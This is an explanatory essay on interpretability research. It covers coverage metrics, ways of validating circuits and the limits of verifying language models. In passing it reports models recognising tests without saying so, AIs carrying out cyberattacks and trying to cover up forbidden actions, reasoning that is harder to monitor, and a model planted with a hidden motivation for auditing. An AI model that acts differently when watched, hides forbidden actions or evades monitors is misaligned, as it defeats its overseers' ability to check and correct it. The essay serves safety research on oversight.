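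In December 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations (listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*). Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) describes a method that needs no questions. Researchers make three copies of a model. They leave the first unchanged and take activations from it. They train the second, the verbaliser, to turn an activation into a passage of text, and the third, the reconstructor, to turn the text back into an activation. They score the result by how close the reconstructed activation is to the original. Like an SAE, the method reconstructs activations, but from an English passage instead of a list of active features.

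Anthropic has applied this to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, both recent frontier models at the time. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, the passages showed signs that the model had recognised it was being tested in 16% of cases, although it never wrote this down. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. In real conversations with users who had agreed to share them, it was under 1%. These results bear on the 3/n rule, which assumes that a model behaves in testing as it does in use.

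The passages can be wrong. One included the false claim that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Readers can catch such errors by checking the text, but they can't check a statement about the model's reasoning that way, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. The method also generates hundreds of words for every activation, which rules out using it on a long transcript in full. The objective may be part of the problem, because it rewards any text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, even if the text includes details that the reconstructor ignores.

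### Back to neurons

In 2026 several groups went back to analyzing neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAE features, and built a method for tracing circuits through neurons. If that result holds up, researchers can trace circuits without a replacement model and avoid the errors it introduces.

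The idea reached a much wider audience with Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, helped establish the view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He now thinks he misread the evidence. The most famous case was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now says it detected a V shape common to both. He blames the incoherent neurons in the model's last layer on faults in its architecture. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer.

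Cammarata explains most of what is left by proposing that neurons grow the way branches do. He describes one that first detected "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate *neuron poles*, since the two can do different things. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

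In 2023, OpenAI's automated project, which Cammarata started, used GPT-4 to write explanations for GPT-2's neurons. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The rise from 1.7% to 90% is partly real progress and partly a change in what people count. The older figure counts neurons whose activations an explanation can predict to a set accuracy, while the newer one counts neurons with a recognisable main purpose. Cammarata acknowledges that the result depends on the threshold for "one thing" and on how far into the weak activations one looks.

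Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. This difference may explain why the older descriptions did badly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a neuron that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, and the automated description of them doesn't mention the name. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

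In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) gives a theoretical argument for expecting models to compress many features into the running list, where space is short, but not into the neurons. The argument is that compression everywhere would create too much interference between features, and correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than the compression saved.

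### Three meanings of "coverage"

Published percentages for how much of a model researchers can describe differ enormously, mostly because they are percentages of different things.

#### Reconstruction

One way to measure how much of a model has been described is to keep only the described parts and see what share of the activations, or of the model's performance, remains. In the best-known older result, from May 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

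Performance is harder to report honestly. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, where the loss measures how badly it predicts the next word. With an SAE inserted at one layer the loss is 2.4, and with that layer's output deleted it is 10. Researchers often reported "loss recovered", which here is (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2.0), or 95%. The figure is high because it compares the SAE with deleting the layer's output, which ruins the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed asking instead how much computing power it would take to train a model that performs only as well as the one with the SAE inserted. For a single SAE of that year at a single layer, he estimated that it would take less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of what the original had needed. Leo Gao, who worked on SAEs at OpenAI, basically agreed.

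The best recent result uses neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each word through a few of its many blocks, or "experts", and through one block that is always on. They left the always-on block unchanged. At each word, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%.

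inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that this came from one model, and ran a version of the test on 23 open models while holding the rise in loss at 2.9%. In all four families of conventional models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons per word went up, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. For an inspector, the number matters more than the share, since it determines how much there is to read. Nor can the inspector strike the other neurons from the design, because a different set is active at the next word. Bushnaq's point applies here too, since a small rise in the loss of a strong model can stand for a lot of training.

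#### Prompts

A second kind of figure is the share of prompts for which a graph gives a satisfying account. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that this was about a quarter of the prompts they had tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying, and they said that even the successful graphs captured only part of the mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model when it came out in 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to today's frontier models, for which the share could be higher or lower. Both the tools and the models have improved since, and it isn't obvious how to draw a graph for a prompt that starts an hour of work by an agent.

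#### Behaviours

The third kind, which a safety inspector would most like to have, is the share of everything the model does that anyone can explain. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models can be explained, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. This is an informed critic's judgement, and nobody could measure the share because nobody has a list of a model's behaviours to divide by.

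Researchers can measure how often interpretability tools help uncover something they planted in a model. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An automated auditor then had to work out the motivation without seeing the training data that caused it. It succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. That is a real improvement, but the best equipped auditor still failed at least 85% of the time.

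Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are therefore compatible. Somebody could know what `speed`, `over` and `torque` stand for in the van's speed limiter without knowing that the limiter cuts the torque at 90. The names are necessary, but the design is in how the parts act on each other. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, hence 3.3 million poles, and Hilton thinks researchers have barely begun to describe the interactions among them. Even on Cammarata's figures, nobody understands 2 to 4% of the poles, which is between 65,000 and 130,000.

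### Why an account of one prompt is not a design

Suppose the van's engineers had no source code, only a recording of the limiter's variables during one drive. The sensors read 60 and 59, the selector gave 60, `over` was false, and the limiter passed on the driver's request. The design covers all speeds and all vans, but the recording, though correct at every step, doesn't include the number 90. It also leaves out the special line for van 4471, unless that was the van being driven.

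The Dallas graph is a recording of that kind, showing that the model used Texas as an intermediate step on one prompt. To get something like a design, researchers would have to state a rule ("given a city, the model retrieves the state, then the capital of the state") and the conditions under which it applies, then test it on other cities, with other wordings, in Finnish, and with the question buried in a long document. The direct path from Dallas to Austin already shows that the rule is incomplete. The model might rely entirely on the indirect path for a small town and hardly use it for a famous city.

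Researchers can't read the rule from the transcoder alone, even though the dot product between one feature's write direction and another's read direction is the same for every prompt. Thirty million features form hundreds of trillions of pairs, and many pairs have a sizeable dot product by accident but never matter, because the two features don't occur together in real text. Researchers still have to run prompts to find out which pairs matter.

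*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* tries to use many prompts at once to find small groups of neurons that do the same job wherever it comes up. It criticizes earlier work for relying on small sets of hand-picked prompts, which assumes that a model divides up its work the way people do. It calls a group necessary if removing it changes the model's predictions substantially, and sufficient if the predictions stay largely the same when the group is kept and the other MLP neurons in the same layers are removed. It measures the change as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

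One group of six neurons handles the article "an". On randomly sampled prompts that call for it, removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99. When the researchers kept the six and four neurons that are always on, but removed the rest of the MLP computation in those layers, the median was 0.053. This is much closer to a piece of design, because it describes a part and its job across inputs, but the job involves only one word. Other researchers have found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out base-10 addition, which is about the most complex behavior that results of this type have explained.

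Even a rule tested on many prompts is only known to hold for the kind of text researchers used. Shone and Dunlap cite 2021 work in which the explanations of neurons changed when researchers switched datasets. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that the founders of the field wanted to anticipate problems nobody had seen yet, including in future models. Those problems are by definition missing from the text that supplies the labels. A neuron labelled "Titanic" from ordinary web pages might have a second use that appears only when the model is running a company's servers.

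### The argument over complete recovery

A verifiable design would require a far more complete description of a model than anyone has today. Researchers must decide whether to keep trying to get one, and two of the most prominent teams have decided to put their effort elsewhere.

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped for something close to full understanding of models. In 2025 he told Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that he saw no path to it, and Wiblin summed up the most ambitious version of the field as "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that models are too messy for researchers ever to understand enough to "give the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability". On this view, interpretability will not supply the missing design for verifying AI models.

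In December 2025, Nanda's team made the change official in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that directly obstruct safe advanced AI, with experiments to show whether a method helps. In a talk at the same time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic. Researchers there wanted to know how Claude Sonnet would behave if it did not recognise a test as a test, and adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

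Anthropic's own team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey says that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models' mechanisms fully, and that it now prefers work likely to matter for safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Jack Lindsey also led the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so he had taken the older programme further than almost anyone.

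His reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Overseers need to read a model's activations more when it writes down less of its reasoning. Claude and other AIs have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. A partial description is often enough for this work, because an investigator who wants to know what led to one bad action doesn't need an account of the other things the model can do.

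The change is weaker evidence about whether interpretability could supply a design for verification than it seems. Nanda's team gave up on complete understanding partly because they thought it unattainable. Lindsey argues in a post that other work is more pressing, which would be true even if a complete design were certain to arrive in ten years.

#### The case for going on

Leo Gao answered the DeepMind post within days, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared working without a mechanistic account to debugging a program by printing out values. Each print gives a little information, but the programmer can work for hours under a false assumption that a proper debugger would reveal at once. Gao thinks a mechanistic account matters most when competing explanations predict the same behaviour, as with a model that may be scheming. He also expects advanced AI to differ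 a good deal from current models, and thinks that knowing why a method works is the best reason to expect it to keep working. His examples of progress come mainly from models trained to have simple internals.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is almost impossible to say in advance what the most important breakthroughs will be good for. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked it out. That is a fair argument for funding some people to pursue full understanding. But an inspector would need to know whether they will succeed in time for a particular model, and the argument gives no reason to expect that they will.

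In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh worries that a verbaliser can invent the reasoning an overseer is trying to monitor, and thinks researchers should either understand the machine or stick to improving a measurable result.

Cammarata's essay gives a different reason for optimism. If the neurons are already legible, researchers can do ordinary science on them without first untangling the network. The essay also drew attention well outside the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in this work during talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

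Other researchers were less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, and Hilton said it would give the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

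How much of a frontier model interpretability can describe today seems to be the main point of disagreement. Shone and Dunlap, who favor neurons as the unit of analysis, found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They still consider the fact readable because the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts. But if one fact involves many neurons, then refusing a dangerous request or misleading a user over a long conversation presumably involves far more, spread over thousands of words. No one has published a neuron-level account of such behavior.

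Neurons can already do some more modest tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had gone through further training. That training reused functions that neurons already had. This matters for keeping a recovered design up to date, because it is some evidence against the fear of Salay and colleagues that retraining changes a network's structure arbitrarily.

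#### Letting AI do the reading

Most of the optimism now rests on automation. People can't examine millions of neurons, but AI agents can, and Cammarata wants researchers to run experiments "at agentic scale". Tigges and colleagues had agents write descriptions of neurons and then tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a model had to simulate the neuron's activations from the description alone. In another, it had to write new text that would make the neuron fire. This second test is stronger than the older scoring because it requires inputs that were not in the sample.

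Automation could well solve the labeling problem within a year or two, but the labels would still need checking. Suppose agents have described all 3.3 million poles of Qwen3-32B, and a human reviewer closely examines a random sample of 3,000 descriptions and finds no errors. By the 3/n rule, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the descriptions are wrong. That still allows for about 3,300 wrong descriptions, and a random sample is a poor way to find the few that somebody, or some process in training, has made hard to spot. The reviewer could have agents do the checking too, but would then need to know how far they tend to miss the same errors as the agents that wrote the descriptions.

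## How can one check that a recovered mechanism is the one the model uses?

Even if every label were right, an inspector would need to know how the labelled parts affect one another. The van's reviewer can read this from the code, but researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the mechanism they proposed still gives the right answer. They can do this in several ways, and those that take less work rule out fewer wrong explanations.

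### Three tests on a two-part circuit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a small example network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X. The output, Y, is 1 if either part is 1 (Y = A OR B). Since A and B always equal X, Y does too.

The output could depend on A alone, on B alone, or on either. The last explanation is correct, because each part can switch the output on without the other.

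#### Ablation

The researcher keeps a proposed circuit C and overwrites the rest of the model, often with zeros or average values. The circuit passes if, for every tested input x,

output(x, with everything outside C overwritten) = output(x).

If the researcher keeps A and sets B to zero, then Y = A OR 0, which is still X, so A passes. B passes by the same reasoning, and so does the pair. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, because A and B are interchangeable.

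This test shows that a circuit is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so only the pair is necessary, but the pair isn't the smallest sufficient circuit. Real models have the same problem. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

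The result also depends on the value the researcher writes in, even when the network stays the same. If that value is 1 instead of 0, keeping only A gives Y = 1 for every input, so A fails and only the pair passes.

This kind of redundancy is common in language models. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described a "hydra effect", in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers ablate an important part.

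#### Swapping activations between inputs

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on a source input and records the activation of some part. The researcher then runs the model on a different, base input, with the recorded activation written into that part. The explanation is a small algorithm with variables of its own, so the researcher can make the same swap there. The explanation passes if, for every pair of inputs,

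model(base, part taken from source) = algorithm(base, variable taken from source).

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds. Here are the four informative swaps for the small circuit, with the output each explanation implies.

| X | Swap | Actual output | "A alone" | "B alone" | "Either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A taken from X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | B taken from X = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
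| 1 | A taken from X = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | B taken from X = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both wrong explanations fail two of the four. The test works because a swap makes A and B disagree, which no input can do. Anthropic's researchers ran a very similar test on a single prompt when they replaced Texas features with California ones and got "Sacramento".

Swaps can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that writing into a chosen subspace of the activations can switch on a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The output then changes as it would if the explanation were correct, but by another route.

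#### Commuting with interventions

The strictest of the three standards is causal abstraction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out the definition, which goes back to Beckers and Halpern. It needs a map τ that translates the network's internal state into the algorithm's variables, with a separate part of the network for each variable. The map also pairs each intervention i on the network with an intervention ω(i) on the algorithm. The condition is that

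τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i), for every intervention that the algorithm allows.

A researcher can intervene on the network and then translate the resulting state into the algorithm's terms, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm. Both orders must give the same values for the intermediate variables and the output.

The explanation "two copies and an OR" meets the condition. So does a simpler one, in which a single variable M copies the input and the output is M, if τ computes M as A OR B. If someone sets A to 1 and B to 0, M is 1 and the algorithm outputs 1, as the network does. A map that computes M from A alone fails, because when A is 0 and B is 1, the algorithm outputs 0 and the network outputs 1.

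Either of the two passing explanations could serve as a design. The simpler one is enough to establish that Y equals X, but an engineer who wants to know what happens if further training damages A needs the one with two copies.

Researchers can't try every intervention on a large model, so they estimate interchange accuracy on a sample of swaps. This means the third test usually reduces to the second.

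### An explanation as an approximate program

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) takes its standard from program analysis. Engineers often analyse a program by running it on simplified values. For the van's speed limiter, an analyser could replace every speed with "below 90" or "at least 90" and work out what each line does to those two symbols. The simplified run approximates what the program means, and there is a theory of when engineers can trust it.

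Palumbo and colleagues treat a neural network as the program and the explanation as the simplified run, with the same number of steps in each. A function α translates the network's activations into the explanation's symbols, and γ translates symbols back into activations. Let T_i(x) be the network's activations after i steps, H_i(x) the explanation's state after i steps, h_i the explanation's i-th step, and R_i the rest of the network after step i. The explanation must satisfy four axioms, each with probability at least 1 − ε over inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

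| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | α(T_i(x)) = H_i(x) |
| Component equivalence | α(T_i(x)) = h_i(α(T_{i−1}(x))) |
| Prefix replaceability | R_i(γ(H_i(x))) = the network's output on x |
| Component replaceability | R_i(γ(h_i(α(T_{i−1}(x))))) = the network's output on x |

The equivalence axioms require comparing internal states, while the replaceability axioms require splicing the explanation into the network and comparing outputs. The component versions give each step of the explanation a correct starting point. The prefix versions run the explanation from the beginning, so mistakes in earlier steps carry into later ones and can add up. If an explanation has fifty steps and each is wrong on a different 2% of inputs, every step is right on 98% of inputs when tested alone, but the whole explanation fails on every input.

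#### The 2-SAT transformer

They tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a formula like "(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)", but with ten clauses and up to five variables. The model has to predict whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

The first layer works as a parser, storing each clause at the position of its second variable. Only 34 of the 512 neurons in the second layer's MLP matter. Each responds to formulas that are true under certain assignments, and if any one of them fires strongly, the model answers "satisfiable". Five variables have 32 possible assignments, so the model could check them all at once by brute force.

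Palumbo and colleagues wrote two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, each neuron fires if the formula is true under any assignment on a list. The other uses decision trees, which can also express that some assignments make a neuron less likely to fire. Here are the error rates ε for the component axioms.

| Step | Internal states differ | Output changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
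| Parser | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| 34 neurons, simple description | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| 34 neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Final step | 0.43% | 0.43% |

The figures are upper limits at 95% confidence. The parser's 0.004% again comes from the 3/n rule, since there were no mismatches on 80,000 test formulas.

The two middle rows show the most useful result. The simple description gives better outputs than the decision trees but describes the neurons much less accurately. A researcher who compared only outputs would have chosen the simple description, even though it gets at least one of the 34 neurons wrong on up to three formulas in ten.

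The good figures warrant caution because the low output errors for the neurons depended on an adjustment, in which γ gave every firing neuron an activation of 2, well above the 0.5 that counts as firing. Without the adjustment, replacing the neurons with the decision trees changed the output on about 25% of formulas, and replacing them with the simple description changed it on 13%. Presumably the output depends on how strongly the neurons fire, which an on-or-off description leaves out.

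The other reason is that the analyst decides what counts as the same state. The parser's score is near-perfect if "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" count as the same clause, but if the order has to match, the error is 85%. Palumbo and colleagues also tested the known Fourier-transform explanation of the modular addition network. It matched perfectly when they ignored differences with no effect on the output, but failed on every input when they rounded the values in its second step to one decimal place. Ignoring harmless differences is reasonable, but the analyst has to decide which are harmless, and the test doesn't check the differences the analyst ignores.

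### Many explanations for one small network

In the two-part circuit, a better test removed the wrong explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether this happens in trained networks. They used networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations instead of searching for a good one. The first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

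They first started from the network and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test input with the rest of the network removed. They then asked which logic gate each neuron in a circuit could be computing, given its activations, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's variables under every swap of activations between inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

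Some of these explanations are probably the same thing in different words. In a similar network that the paper describes in detail, one explanation says that a neuron computes "at least one input is on", and another says that it computes "neither input is on", with 0 and 1 exchanged. An engineer would treat these as the same design. But the same network also has a real ambiguity, because either of two neurons could be the one that carries "at least one input is on", and both versions pass every swap.

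As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

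When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, however, the number of competing explanations fell, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model performs an enormous number of tasks, so its behavior may be less ambiguous than that of a toy network with one task. The researchers acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but say that anyone who thinks the ambiguity disappears in larger models should show why. So far, the evidence supports only the conclusion that a perfect score on these tests does not by itself mean that an explanation is the only one.

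### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. It produced this false result because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar cases from AI in which researchers applied a method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and still got a plausible explanation. Heap and colleagues found seemingly interpretable sparse autoencoder features in randomly initialised transformers. Maps that highlight the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision can still look sensible after researchers randomise the classifier's weights.

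Causal abstraction is vulnerable in the same way. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers can use any map τ, however complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network fits any algorithm. In their experiments, the task was to complete a sentence mentioning two people with the name of the one who receives something. They reached 100% interchange accuracy with language models whose weights were random, and got near-perfect fits for trained models too small to do the task.

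A sufficiently flexible map from a model's activations to an algorithm's variables can do the algorithm's computation itself. As long as the activations still distinguish one input from another, the map can work out the variables from them, and the score then measures the map rather than the model. Most researchers prevent this by allowing only linear maps, but there is evidence that models represent some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. They found that simpler maps are enough for a perfect fit as training progresses, so the complexity of the map may itself be informative.

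#### Testing against an explicit alternative

The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to run the whole method again on networks that lack the mechanism. If the explanation of the real network scores T, and the same method scores T_1 to T_B on B randomised networks, then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

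The paper tries this on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property from a model's activations. One set of probes used the layers of BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomised copies only in the middle layers. Layers that fail this comparison may still contain the information, because the words in a text carry a lot of information about sentiment and grammar, and much of it survives a pass through random layers. A good score is therefore not evidence that the model computed the property.

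Besides comparing the model with one that has random weights, researchers can re-randomise a single block, rotate the activations at one layer, shuffle the labels or use a half-trained version of the model. Each test rules out a different mistake. Several take no more compute than running the model once, so they are practical for large models.

The paper acknowledges that this is a low bar. A random network would probably fail the tests that the OR circuit passes, so the control would reject none of the three explanations of that circuit. To handle such cases, the paper asks researchers to state which questions an explanation has to answer and what kinds of explanation they considered. If several fit equally well, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one. Adding questions can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly but cannot enlarge it. In the OR circuit, adding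 one kind of question reduced the set to one. In a large model with many redundant pathways, nobody knows beforehand which interventions would distinguish the explanations.

### Circuits with proofs

Every test so far depends on a sample of inputs, swaps, or both. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the sample with a proof, using software built to verify small neural networks. The paper offers two main guarantees, each with a tolerance δ.

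- *Input robustness:* for every input within a small distance of a given one, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's.
- *Patching robustness:* on the given inputs, the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's whatever values the rest of the network takes, as long as some input in a stated region could produce them.

In the OR circuit, the second guarantee rules out "A alone", because B can be 1 while X is 0.

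To check the first guarantee, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and have the verifier try to prove that the outputs never differ by more than δ. To find a circuit, they start from the whole network and remove one part at a time, leaving a part out only if the verifier can prove that the guarantee still holds.

They compared this with an ordinary search that tests each removal on sampled inputs. The networks were image classifiers and similar models from the annual verification competition's benchmarks. The parts considered for removal were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others.

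| Images | Sampled circuits that met the guarantee | Average size, sampled | Average size, proven | Time, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the proven circuits met the guarantee, by construction. They were only about one to three parts larger than the sampled circuits, so the sampled circuits may have been missing very little. Yet most of the sampled circuits stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the image. The results for patching robustness were similar. Circuits found by overwriting the rest of the network with zeros or averages met the guarantee 33% to 63% of the time.

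These results are much stronger than an average score, but they hold only in small neighbourhoods around particular images, the same kind of region that Geng and colleagues had found too small to include the images in a test set. Prompts have no obvious equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, since changing one word can change the whole meaning. Even on small networks, proof was roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times slower than the sampled search, which took less than half a second per circuit, and Hadad and colleagues accept that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. A provably faithful circuit also reproduces the network's mistakes, like D1 in the van.

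Proof also doesn't make an explanation unique. One of their examples is a network with inputs x1 and x2 that combines the outputs of six parts by XOR. The first part computes x2 and the other five cancel out, so the network outputs x2. Among those five, the second part computes x1 and the fourth computes x1 XOR x2. The first part alone is a faithful circuit for every possible input. So is the pair of the second and fourth, because x1 XOR x1 XOR x2 is x2. Giving the remaining parts the values they would have on any other single input doesn't distinguish the two circuits either, because those values cancel in both cases.

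### When the choice of explanation matters

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that none of this matters as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the model. Physics offers a precedent: the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics use different terms but give identical predictions, and engineers use whichever is convenient. The differences between two recovered designs would be just as harmless if the designs agreed on every prediction.

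The explanations of the OR circuit agree only on the tested inputs. Suppose that, in a chat model, A responds to the name of a nerve agent and B responds to a description of how to make one. Every harmful prompt in the test set contains both, and every harmless prompt contains neither. The model is required to refuse all requests for a method.

Suppose the model refuses only because of A, and B has no effect. Keeping A and B and overwriting everything else preserves every refusal, so the explanation "either one triggers refusal" passes the ablation test. An inspector who checks that explanation against the requirement will conclude that the model refuses requests that describe the agent without naming it, when it actually answers them. A researcher can expose the error with a swap, by writing B's activation from a harmful prompt into a harmless one and seeing that the model doesn't refuse.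 Behavioural testing could also find the fault, but only if someone thought to write a prompt that describes the agent without naming it.

To verify a model, an inspector needs all the explanations that passed the tests to lead to the same conclusion about whether the model meets the requirement. The inspector doesn't need to narrow them down to one. If their conclusions differ, researchers have to find a swap or an input for which the explanations predict different results, and try it. The range of the tests also matters more than a high score on them, because an explanation with an error rate of 0.1% on ordinary conversations may be wrong on the rare prompts that the requirement is about.

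For the XOR network, an inspector could check the requirement against all 45,500 explanations, because a computer can list them. Nobody can list every explanation for a language model, so an inspector can check only the ones researchers have proposed, and the model may be using a different one.

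## What could the unexplained part of the computation contain?

Even if the inspector's list includes the right explanation, that explanation will describe only part of the model. Unexplained computation is whatever an explanation leaves out, and every published explanation of a large language model leaves out a good deal. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. An inspector could ignore the unexplained computation if it only made small corrections to mechanisms researchers had already described, but it might also contain separate functions, like the line for van 4471.

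### Where explanations leave things out

An SAE's reconstruction error is the difference between the model's activations, x, and the SAE's reconstruction of them, x̂. The model's later layers use x, but researchers can describe only x̂, so their explanation leaves out any information those layers use from the error.

In an attribution graph, the unexplained part of the computation appears as error nodes, the correction terms that make the replacement model match the real one. An error node feeds into other nodes but has no inputs of its own, so a person tracing the graph backwards from the answer has to stop there. This happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Anthropic's researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

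Models depend heavily on the part of the computation that error nodes stand for. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in circuits made of SAE features, removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupts the model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that error terms hold only for the input on which researchers computed them, so someone who derives a general rule from twenty graphs cannot use it to work out the error terms on a twenty-first prompt.

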